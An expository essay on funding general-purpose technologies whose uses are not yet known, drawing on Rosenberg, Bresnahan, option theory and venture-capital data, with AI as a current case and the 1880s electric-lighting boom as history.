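# Investing in AI before its uses are known

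## Why the uses of a general-purpose technology are hard to predict

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make further inventions. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). The people who pay for the early versions of such a technology usually cannot tell which uses will earn the money back.

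### Definitions

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the term its usual meaning by listing three properties. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. It can keep improving technically, so its price falls or its performance rises over a long period. It also has what the paper calls innovational complementarities: improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it, and inventions in those industries make further improvements to the technology more profitable.

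Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute the pervasiveness of general-purpose technologies to a generic function. Steam engines and electric motors both deliver continuous rotary motion, while microchips deliver binary logic, the switching of signals between two states. Few people saw at the time how widely these functions could be used, though it looks obvious in hindsight. Sewing, polishing and cutting were manual jobs that hardly looked like work for a rotating shaft, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that few would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. They also show that when the makers of a general-purpose technology and its users deal only at arm's length, both invest too little and too late, because each side gains from the other's inventions but finds them hard to forecast.

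An application is a use of a technology that someone pays for or gains from. A killer application is a use so valuable that people buy the technology to get it, as the spreadsheet was for the personal computer. A complementary innovation is a further invention or reorganisation that a technology needs before it yields most of its value. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their plants before they got the full benefit of electric motors.

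Complementary innovation can determine whether a buyer gains anything from a technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cite research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. All of the hospitals could buy the software, but they differed in the local ability to reorganize work around it.

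Risk also differs from uncertainty. A casino faces risk. It doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and can price every bet. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, and sometimes nobody can even list the possible outcomes. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought even "uncertainty" was too mild a word for the eventual uses of the laser or the computer. He suggested "ignorance", because the people making decisions had no useful probability distribution. Several things are also unknown at once, and nobody knows how they affect each other. In that position, he argued, there is little reason to believe that a well-defined best investment exists.

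### Rosenberg's sources of uncertainty

Rosenberg argued that a working product settles some questions but opens new ones, mostly economic: what people will use it for, what else it needs, and who will pay for it. He was disputing a view he attributed to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that an entrepreneur acts on very poor information but a successful innovation settles the large questions and leaves imitators with an easy task. Rosenberg gave several overlapping reasons why uncertainty remains after technical success. Five matter most to an investor.

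New technologies usually arrive in a primitive state. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, and a machine that needs 18,000 tubes to work at once will often fail. Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably satisfy world demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thought this judgement was not necessarily far wrong for the computer of the late 1940s. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable the machine would become, and the demand that would follow. According to business surveys Rosenberg cites, about 80 per cent of research and development spending went to improving existing products.

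An invention's usefulness can depend on later inventions. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent it on the grounds that light waves had never been important to communications. The lawyers were right about the telephone system they knew. A laser is little use for carrying calls without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. To see the laser's value to their employer, the lawyers would have had to foresee better fibre and its use with lasers.

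People also tend to understand a new technology as an improvement to the old one. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". His contemporaries thought of the telephone mainly as a way for businesses to exchange specific messages, such as the terms of a contract, because that was how businesses used the telegraph. Western Union, the telegraph company, had the most experience of electrical communication, but it valued the patent by the standards of its existing trade and turned it down at $100,000. Three years later, it was willing to leave the telephone business if Bell promised to stay out of telegraphy.

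Many inventions begin as solutions to one narrow problem. British inventors built the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later improvements allowed it to power textile factories and iron mills. It then came to power railways and steamships, which even a careful study of the market for mine drainage would not have predicted. Before the Civil War, transport was its main use in the United States, ahead of manufacturing. Later still, it generated electricity, which had many uses that steam could not serve directly.

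The last difficulty is that somebody has to identify people's needs before anyone can serve them. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected it to carry private messages between two points that wires could not join, such as a ship and the shore. His intended customers were steamship companies, newspapers and navies. It was no advantage to them that everyone within range could listen in. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant without Marconi's technical education, pictured the same equipment bringing news and music into every household, and his vision prevailed under his leadership of the radio company RCA after the First World War. Others in the trade had trouble imagining such uses. One future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass public.

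Rosenberg also observed that a new technology has to pass an economic test as well as a technical one. His example was the supersonic airliner Concorde, which passed the technical test spectacularly but failed the economic one, costing British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

Rosenberg himself called his evidence "anecdotal". He deliberately chose anecdotes that include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and he considered only technologies with significant economic consequences. This suits his purpose of explaining why people misjudge successes, but it excludes any technology that experts rightly dismissed. The stories therefore give good reason to distrust a confident forecast of what a technology is for, but no reason to think that people will find uses for a technology that has no visible ones. Rosenberg says at the outset that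 the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail.

In a reply published with Rosenberg's essay, the economic historian Joel Mokyr disputed Rosenberg's view that forecasters had failed for lack of imagination. He argued that earlier generations imagined a great deal and got most of it wrong. They expected common space travel and all-powerful central governments, he wrote, and few of them foresaw decentralised information and communication. If he is right, forecasters overestimate some developments and underestimate others, which is harder for an investor to correct for than a steady bias towards caution. Mokyr also pointed to a source of uncertainty that Rosenberg had left out, the resistance of people who expect to lose from an invention or who disapprove of it.

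### An inventor who does not know who will build on the invention

Rosenberg explains why forecasts fail, but not how that failure affects the decision to invest. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, addresses this with a small model. It starts from the fact that knowledge in a market economy is scattered. A firm has technical knowledge of what it can make and market knowledge of what is already on sale. It usually lacks what Bresnahan calls entrepreneurial knowledge, which is knowledge of what firms in other industries might invent or need.

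Suppose that someone could invent A, and that someone else, in another industry, could later invent B, which is worth more in combination with A. The gain that the inventor of A can expect is

V(A) − r + s × k × V(A,B)

Here r is the cost of inventing A, and V(A) is what A earns by itself. V(A,B) is the extra value created when somebody combines A with B, and s is the share of that value that goes to A's inventor. Entrepreneurial knowledge is measured by k, the probability that A's inventor assigns to finding a B that works well with A.

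Made-up figures show how much the project's return depends on k. Suppose A costs 100 and earns 40 by itself, combining it with B adds 400, and A's inventor keeps a 0.3 share of that added value. Without B, the project loses 60. With B, the inventor's share of the added value is 120, which has to be multiplied by k.

| k, the judged probability of finding B | Expected gain from the combination | Expected result for A's inventor |
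|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | −36 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 72 | +12 |

The costs, the technology and the eventual value are the same in every row. An inventor who puts the chance of B appearing at 0.2 decides not to develop A, and one who puts it at 0.6 goes ahead. If B appears, A's inventor makes a profit of 60, so the person who decided against it will look foolish to later historians, even though the decision was sensible given what that person knew.

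Promising the inventor a larger share, through stronger patents for example, works badly when ignorance is the problem, because s is multiplied by k. At k = 0.2 the inventor would need three quarters of the extra value to break even. Below k = 0.15 even all of it would not be enough, and at k = 0 the size of the share makes no difference. Bresnahan compares this to "pushing on a rope". A larger share for the first inventor may also leave less for the inventor of B, who acts later and with better information.

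Launching a product changes what other people know. Once A is on sale, the potential inventor of B no longer has to guess whether something like A will exist, and can buy it, take it apart, see who its customers are and design B to fit. Bresnahan writes this better-informed probability as a capital K, which is higher than k. If B has the same costs, earnings and share as A, and the launch of A raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected result for B's inventor rises from −36 to +48. Customers also learn by experiment what the technology can do for them, and their purchases show its makers which features to improve. Most of this knowledge is free to people who did not pay for the launch.

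So somebody has to go first, and Bresnahan describes two ways this happens. In a planned initiative, a firm builds the general technology on speculation and counts on other industries to follow. The firm needs a fair idea of what many different industries would want, and he finds such initiatives scarce in office automation because few firms have that knowledge. In technological convergence, an idea he takes from Rosenberg, separate industries first solve their own problems, and someone later notices what the solutions have in common and sells it to everybody. Excess optimism can also lead someone to go first, since an inventor who overestimates the chance of finding a B has a stronger incentive to build A. In the model, an inventor can make that mistake even when no B exists.

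There is some tension between this model and Rosenberg's essay. If investors are as ignorant as he describes, they have no good estimate of k. They can instead solve the formula for the k at which A's inventor breaks even, which in the example is 60 divided by 120, or 0.5. An investor may find it easier to judge whether the chance is better than even than to estimate it exactly. But the combination's value of 400 is also a guess. If it turns out to be worth only 200, A's inventor breaks even only if B is certain, and if it is worth 1,200, a chance of one in six is enough. The model is most useful for showing which unknowns most affect the decision, because nobody has enough information at the start to calculate a precise return.

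### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or computer code on request, is a general-purpose technology. It takes the three properties in turn. On spread, it reports that the US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using some form of AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had put the figure at 88 per cent in November 2025. The figures differ largely because the Census Bureau samples American firms of all sizes, most of them small, while McKinsey's responses come mainly from large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

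They see further invention in the products that others have built on the models, such as assistants that write and test software by themselves or handle a clinic's paperwork. Their evidence of continued improvement is an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They add that generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that, like the microscope, makes research cheaper.

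Whether a technology is general-purpose affects how long it contributes to growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The light bulb gave workplaces a one-time gain in productivity, and its direct effect on growth faded when everybody had one. The dynamo kept leading to new products and new ways of arranging work, so its effect lasted much longer. Investors who think AI is more like the dynamo than the light bulb will expect it to have uses beyond those already visible.

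Economists disagree about whether AI is a general-purpose technology. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as one for the sake of argument, but they note that it may instead be an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one part of a broader technology of data science, or not general-purpose at all. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis observed that such classifications usually rely on hindsight and so come too late for managers. They looked for an earlier signal in online job postings and concluded that machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was relatively likely to qualify. The postings are useful evidence of demand across many employers, but they don't show whether firms succeeded in doing what they hoped to do.

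The property most in doubt is complementary innovation. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) described the early commercial uses of AI as narrow but extremely profitable. He argued that AI would need further innovations to serve many industries. The early gains went largely to companies such as Google and Amazon, which already had the data and could change their procedures quickly. Baily and colleagues take this argument seriously and call it an open question whether other firms will reorganise as much as a true general-purpose technology requires.

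Researchers also disagree about how large AI's effect on the economy will be and when it will come. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three properties of a general-purpose technology. But they find that its effects on national productivity have been small so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects smaller gains than in the computer age because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are much more optimistic. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they expect long delays before it raises measured growth.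 For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a more reasonable baseline than anything above 10 per cent.

Much of this spread in forecasts comes from forecasters' different assumptions. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which put different inputs into the same formula and get very different results. Agreeing on a growth figure would not settle whether AI is a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, defines these technologies by their technical characteristics rather than their effects on the wider economy, so AI could qualify without producing the boom some people forecast.

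Almost all of these studies deal with supply, or how much more people could produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects that few of them address what the higher productivity will be for. Sarnoff, unlike Marconi, had an answer to that question for radio. Estimates of how many existing tasks AI can speed up cannot answer it for AI.

Companies are investing in AI before they know how it will be used. Baily and colleagues attribute part of the recent wave of spending on data centres and power generation to the expectation that generative AI will become a killer application with millions of simultaneous users. They describe this investment as irreversible and warn that when such forecasts have proved wrong in the past, the unused capacity has done substantial damage.

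## How investors fund a technology whose uses are unknown

An investor who doesn't know what a technology will be used for can still limit how much money is at stake before finding out. Five common ways to do this are to pay in instalments, wait, make many small bets, back capable people and let them look for a use, and pay for infrastructure that many applications would need. Many investors combine several of these.

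### Staged financing

In staged financing, an investor pays in instalments and releases each new one only after learning something from the last. Suppose a venture costs 100 and has a 10% chance of paying 800. The expected receipts are 80, so an investor who pays the full 100 upfront should expect to lose 20.

Now suppose the first 10 pays for a test, such as a prototype or a trial with a few customers, that always shows whether the venture is good. The investor spends the other 90 only if the venture passes, so the expected gain is −10 + 0.1 × (800 − 90), or 61.

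Real tests sometimes pass bad ventures. If this one passes 20 per cent of them, the chance of a pass rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. Only about 36 per cent of the ventures that pass are good, but it is still well worth paying 90 for a 36 per cent chance of 800. The overall expected gain is 44.8.

| How the investor pays | Expected spending | Expected receipts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
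| 100 at once | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 10 for a perfect test, then 90 on a pass | 19 | 80 | 61 |
| The same, but the test passes 20% of bad ventures | 35.2 | 80 | 44.8 |
| The same, but the test also fails half of the good ones | 30.7 | 40 | 9.3 |

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) argues that a new company's odds of success are low and that nobody can know them until somebody invests, so funding one is like paying for an experiment. A clear failure at the first stage is useful because investors can then avoid spending the money meant for later stages.

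The first instalment also buys a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest more later. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) based a theory of investment on the similarity between such rights and the options traders buy on shares. *Real Options*, a work on telecommunications investment, divides a project's value into what it would earn under a fixed plan and what managers gain by being able to change the plan. In the example, the fixed plan is worth −20. The perfect test adds 81, because it gives a 0.9 chance of saving 90, so the project is worth 61.

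An investor who stages the funding also needs to know less about the odds. Paying everything at once breaks even only if the chance of success is at least 12.5 per cent, while staging with the perfect test lowers that threshold to 1.4 per cent.

Failing a good venture is a worse mistake than passing a bad one, because the investor misses a gain of 710 in the first case and loses only 90 in the second. This mistake is a particular danger with a general-purpose technology, because any test has to try a specific use. Western Union could have carefully tested the telephone for business messages and still have learned little about what households would pay for it.

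In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that a test may also be inconclusive, so that the venture needs more money for another attempt. If the chance of that is one in three each time, only about 11 per cent of ventures still have no clear result after two rounds, and 0.4 per cent after five. Even so, an investor can't know at the start how much money a given venture will need.

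Staging therefore works better when investors can learn about a venture cheaply. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that investors increasingly "spray and pray", putting a little money into many young, unproven teams and following up less often. The pattern was strongest in industries where technical change had most reduced the cost of starting a business. Staging can also involve very large sums, as in Microsoft's successive investments in OpenAI.

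### When later investors withdraw

A venture funded in instalments has to keep finding investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf define financing risk as the danger that later investors will refuse to fund a venture even though its prospects, if fully funded, have not changed. Venture investment fell sharply in 2001 and 2008. In October 2008 Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, warned a colleague that any company with less than a year's cash was in trouble.

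Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that rational investors can abandon a sound venture because a shortage of funding lowers what the venture is worth today. A company that might buy the venture offers less when it knows the venture has no other source of money. Each investor then has a good reason to stay away because the others are staying away, even if the next instalment would otherwise be a good bet.

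The settings they use for their charts give an idea of the size of the effect. In each period, a venture needs 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding a buyer and a 20 per cent chance of failing. Otherwise it needs another 100. A buyer pays 300 if funding is available in the next period and 100 if it isn't. If funding is always available, the venture is worth 50 more than it costs. If funding is available now but has a one in five chance of drying up by the next period, that figure falls to about 23. Once funding has dried up, with a one in five chance of returning, the figure is about −35 and nobody invests. The technology and the founders' actions are the same in all three cases. Some ventures can raise money even when funding has dried up and others are too weak to raise it at any time, so financing risk affects those in between.

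A richer investor doesn't solve the problem, because in a funding drought that investor faces the same poor prospects as everybody else and has the same reason to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that the investor would need enough capital to fund the venture indefinitely from the returns on that capital. At a 10 per cent return per period, the investor would have to set aside $50 million for a venture that needs $5 million a period.

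An investor can protect a venture with a binding promise to keep paying, or with a larger sum at the start, but either one gives up the option to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that founders like running their companies and will spend whatever they have, even after bad news. In the earlier example, an investor who protects the venture by handing over all 100 again has an expected loss of 20. The more a venture depends on experiments, the more it costs to protect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf contrast a coal-fired power station with a new kind of biofuel refinery. The power station's backers can commit all the money at the start because the technology is established, but the refinery first needs pilot tests and a demonstration plant, and has to raise money after each.

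Some investors contract to provide more money if a venture reaches a stated milestone. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that these contracts rarely cover more than one future round and that milestones are hard to define for novel projects. Milestones are even harder to define when nobody knows what the product is for.

Financing risk may also help explain why ventures funded in booms fail so often, which many people take as proof that investors were careless. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that when money is easy to raise, investors can give small sums to more experimental ventures, which would fail more often anyway. They had earlier found that ventures funded in booms failed more often, but that the successful ones were worth more and produced more patents. High share prices might explain part of the extra value, but they don't explain the patents so easily. Carelessness and useful experimentation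 can also occur in the same boom, and we can't tell from the failure rate alone how much there was of each.

### Waiting

An investor can also keep the money and see what happens. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows why waiting can be the right choice even when investing now would be profitable. In his example, a factory costs 800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

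Building now brings in income worth 1,100, which is 300 more than the factory costs. A firm that waits a year loses this year's sale, but it can then choose to build only if the price has risen, and that plan is worth 386 today. So the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than 642, the firm should build immediately, because the lost sale would matter more than the protection against a fall in price. The gain from waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

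But Pindyck's firm learns the new price whether or not anybody builds a factory. With a general-purpose technology, as in Bresnahan's model, much of the information comes from someone launching a product, so if every investor waits, nobody gets that information. Waiting works best for an investor who can learn from other people's spending and still buy in later at a reasonable price. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest early to keep competitors out. By the time a use is obvious, the early investors may own the patents or have most of the customers.

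These calculations also require odds. When the odds are known, more risk makes an option more valuable. If the widget price could go to 200 or 0 instead of 150 or 50, Pindyck's firm would still gain 300 by building now, but waiting would be worth 636, because the firm wouldn't build if the price fell.

According to *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002), not knowing the odds instead lowers the option's value. The paper assumes a cautious firm that judges each choice by the worst odds it finds plausible. Suppose the owner of Pindyck's factory plan thinks the chance of a price rise could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The owner then uses 0.3, which makes building now worth 100 and waiting worth 232. Both figures have fallen, but building has lost more, so the firm has a stronger reason to wait.

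*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) uses the same cautious rule and also finds that the option is worth less, but concludes that the investor should act sooner. In its example, a project that costs 145 has risen in value to 150, so investing now gains 5. Waiting offers a chance to gain 80 in the next period, but the investor discounts future gains heavily. If the chance is one in two, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If it could be as low as one in four, the cautious investor values waiting at 4 and invests now.

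The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens after the investment. Miao and Wang's investor gets a known payoff by investing, so only waiting involves unknown odds. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm still doesn't know what its factory will earn after building it. Someone funding an early general-purpose technology is usually in the same position as that firm, since owning part of a laboratory or a network doesn't reveal what customers will want from it.

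The same difficulty affects the staged venture. If its chance of success could be anything from 1 to 20 per cent, the option to run the perfect test and then decide is worth anything from −2.9 to 132. An investor who assumed the worst would refuse to pay for the test, while one who took the middle of the range would pay. Option theory explains why being able to stop or wait is valuable, but it can't give a reliable price when the odds are this vague.

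### Many small bets

An investor who backs twenty independent ventures, each with a 0.1 chance of success, has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88 chance of at least one success but can still be likely to lose money. If each venture costs 100 and each success returns 800, the investor needs three successes to make a profit on the 2,000 invested, and the chance of three or more is only 32 per cent. Spreading money over bets that lose money on average makes the loss more predictable but doesn't remove it.

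Combining this approach with staging works much better. An investor who spends 10 on a perfect test of each of 20 ventures pays 200 for the tests, plus 90 for each venture that passes. One success covers all these costs, so the investor has an 88 per cent chance of a profit and can lose at most 200.

Few venture investments earn large returns. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) reports data from the venture firm Correlation Ventures in which 65 per cent of investments returned less than they cost and only 4 per cent returned more than ten times their cost. According to *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023), Correlation Ventures made two such studies, one of more than 21,000 investments from 2004 to 2013 and the other of more than 27,000 from 2009 to 2018.

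Returns are even more concentrated than those percentages suggest. *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses records from Horsley Bridge, which had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6 per cent of the investments, which had taken 4.5 per cent of the money, produced about 60 per cent of the returns. An investor who held all the others but missed those few would have missed most of the returns.

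Returns also vary widely between whole funds. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 funds started between 2017 and 2025, most of them small. Among those started in 2019, a fund at the 90th percentile was worth 3.01 times the money paid in, compared with 1.9 times at the 75th, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy with Key Performers* (2026). These values include companies the funds have not yet sold, so the final returns may differ.

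Such skewed returns make past averages a poor guide. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* fits a power-law curve to the records, with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times cost. Under this curve, about 67 per cent of investments return less than they cost and 3 per cent return more than ten times their cost, which is close to Correlation Ventures' figures. But about two thirds of the curve's average return comes from investments that return more than 1,000 times their cost, and the paper puts the largest returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times. The average therefore depends mostly on successes so rare that a sample may contain none.

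The 88 per cent chance of at least one success also assumes that the ventures succeed or fail independently, which isn't true of twenty companies that build on the same new technology. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology proves useful. If it does, each company has a 0.2 chance of success, and if it doesn't, all of them fail. Each company still has a 0.1 chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49 per cent. Adding more companies cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

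In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulate a milder version of this problem with 40 investments, each with a 4 per cent chance of becoming a very large success. The chance that none succeeds on that scale is 19.6 per cent if the investments are independent, and 32.4 per cent if they are all in one industry and tend to rise and fall together. Spreading them over five industries reduces it only to 29.2 per cent, and it returns to 32.5 per cent when the model also allows for shared locations and similar founders. Choosing better companies also helps less when outcomes are linked. Doubling each company's chance to 8 per cent cuts the risk of having no very large success from 19.6 to 3.7 per cent if the investments are independent, but only from 33.4 to 14 per cent in the full model. The direction of these results is more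 reliable than their size, because Sakamoto and colleagues had to assume how strongly the investments' outcomes are linked overall, using a figure from research on bank loans.

A broad portfolio may also be hard to assemble. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that a larger share of the money invested in American ventures now goes to fewer companies. A fund that invests in proportion to this market will depend on a few companies for its returns, even if it owns many.

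### People or a research agenda

Investors can choose people instead of a product. If the first use fails, a capable team can try another, while a company organised around one product may have nothing left. Suppose the venture in the first example can try up to three different uses, each with a 10 per cent chance of success and a perfect test that costs 10. Its overall chance of success is 27 per cent, and the plan is worth 165.

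But three separate ventures would be worth 183, because the investor could profit from more than one success. The case for backing one team therefore depends on the team learning from each failure, so that its second attempt has better odds than a new team's first. The case is also stronger when few people understand the technology and there aren't three separate ventures to fund.

An investor who backs a research agenda pays for progress on a general problem and leaves the choice of application until later. This suits a technology that improves with research, but it is hard to know when to stop funding it. A laboratory can produce excellent results for years without showing that anyone will pay for them, and founders who like their work will usually want to continue.

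The best researchers may also be the wrong people to work out how a technology will be used. An investor who relied on Marconi's technical judgement would have been right about radio equipment but would have misjudged who would want it. Earlier success is some evidence of ability, but there are so few large winners that it is hard to tell ability from luck.

### Infrastructure

An investor who can't pick the winning application can pay for infrastructure that all the candidates would need. If ten applications each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. The infrastructure's owner can sell to whichever ones succeed, so it is more likely to find a customer than any one application is to succeed.

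But one successful application may not use enough of the infrastructure to pay for it. And if several investors follow the same reasoning and build too much, competition lowers the price, and most of the gain goes to the applications and their customers. Applications are often cheaper to start than infrastructure and easier to test on customers, although each is much more likely to fail.

Infrastructure also ties the investor to the technology. Pindyck uses the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can't recover much by selling the plant, because other steel companies face the same fall in demand. Specialised computers may also lose most of their value if demand for AI as a whole is disappointing, even if they can serve hundreds of AI applications.

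Building in stages would limit this danger, but some infrastructure can't be divided into useful parts. An ocean cable carries no messages until it reaches the other side, so its builder can stop partway if costs rise or demand looks weaker, but can't see how customers use it before it is finished. The owner of a data centre, by contrast, can open one hall, see how quickly it fills, and then decide whether to build the next.

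Dividing the work usually raises its total cost. Suppose a full installation costs 100, while two halves built separately cost 60 each. If the chance of needing the second half is p, building in halves costs 60 + 60p on average, which is cheaper only when p is below two thirds. If building everything at once saved more, it would be the cheaper choice even for an owner who was less sure of needing the second half.

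The source of the money determines how long the owner can wait for an application. Shareholders share in the whole gain if a project succeeds, but a lender gets back only the loan plus interest. The venture in the first example has a 0.1 chance of success, so a lender would need a promise of 1,000 on success just to break even, and the venture would then have only 800. Lenders therefore look for projects with steady income or assets they could sell after a default.

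Suppose that infrastructure costs 100 and will be worth 300 when an application arrives. If that takes eight years, the 300 is worth about 140 today at a 10 per cent annual rate of return, so a shareholder who can wait still makes a profit. But suppose the owner borrowed 70 of the 100 and has to repay it after five years. Without an application the infrastructure earns no income, so the owner has to find new money or hand the infrastructure to the lender. The gain in year eight may then go to whoever bought the infrastructure cheaply in year five. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare financing risk to the position of a large company that has to issue new bonds to replace old ones.

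Shareholders cannot wait indefinitely either. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own investors after about ten years, and a model by Parry suggests that venture funding is biased against projects that take a long time to pay off. A company with large profits from another business can wait longest, since it can keep paying interest on an idle asset. The risk of the debt-funded data centres built for AI since 2023 therefore depends heavily on their owners' other income.

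## Electric power, 1880 to 1930

The first companies to sell electricity from central stations built them for lighting. Streetcars, electrochemical works and factory motors came later, and productivity in American manufacturing did not rise much until the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened. Many early investors had lost their money long before then, although electricity became as important as they had hoped.

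### Edison and J. P. Morgan's circle

A central station generates electricity and supplies it by wire to many paying customers. Thomas Edison opened one in New York's financial district on 4 September 1882, throwing the switch in the offices of the banker J. P. Morgan. It had 59 customers by the end of the month and 513 by the end of the year, according to MoneyWeek's *4 September 1882*. Electric light was a luxury at first, and most buyers were wealthy households, hotels, restaurants and theatres.

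Morgan and his partners were among Edison's early backers, but Edison had raised only $1.8 million before 1886, as Kennedy and Delargy report in *The False Start* (2025). Outside investors wouldn't pay for manufacturing. According to Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future?* (2020), Edison and his co-workers started their lamp factory with $10,000 of their own money, and had reportedly put in only $35,000 by 1883. In 1892 Morgan helped to merge Edison's manufacturing business with a rival, Thomson-Houston, to form General Electric, which grew into one of the world's largest industrial firms. American companies seldom sold shares to the public in the early 1880s, so the amounts Morgan's circle invested and earned are much harder to establish than those of British shareholders.

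### The British boom and collapse

In 1882 British investors paid £2.2 million in cash for shares in 39 electrical ventures. Nearly half went to Anglo-American Brush and the 16 companies that had bought licences from it. Brush owned the rights outside North America to a system of arc lamps, which were bright enough for streets and railway stations but too harsh for living rooms. By the end of the year Brush and its licensees had raised £1.2 million, more than three times what Edison raised before 1886.

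Most buyers of Brush's £10 shares had paid only £4 at first and owed the rest whenever the directors called for it. The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a report from London that summer, described a "mania" in which these partly paid shares had sold at £39. The Economist had already printed a warning in May, which *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011), an early version of their 2020 article, discusses at length. The Economist's writer was willing to assume that electric light had a vast future, but pointed out that railway shares had never regained their 1846 prices even though the railways had prospered. The writer thought competition between lighting systems would keep shareholders from growing rich, while the people selling them the companies might do well.

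In August 1882 Brush's directors paid out the cash from the licences as a special dividend of 100 per cent, and gave themselves a bonus based on it. In December they called on shareholders for more money to repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. By early 1884 the partly paid shares had fallen to £1. Someone who had bought a share at £39 and then paid £4 in calls had lost £42, less any dividends received. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their cash.

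Spreading money across companies didn't help much. An imaginary investor in the 2011 paper put £100 into each of 38 electrical companies at the first opportunity in 1882 and had lost 57 per cent by the end of 1883. By 1914 the original £3,800 had produced £714 in dividends and liquidation payments, and the remaining shares were worth about £24. The companies owned different patents, but they all depended on the same new market and the same supply of willing investors.

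Some people did profit. Patent sellers received almost as much from the 1882 companies as shareholders ever got back. The promoter Osborne O'Hagan allegedly made £100,000 by trading shares in one Brush licensee.

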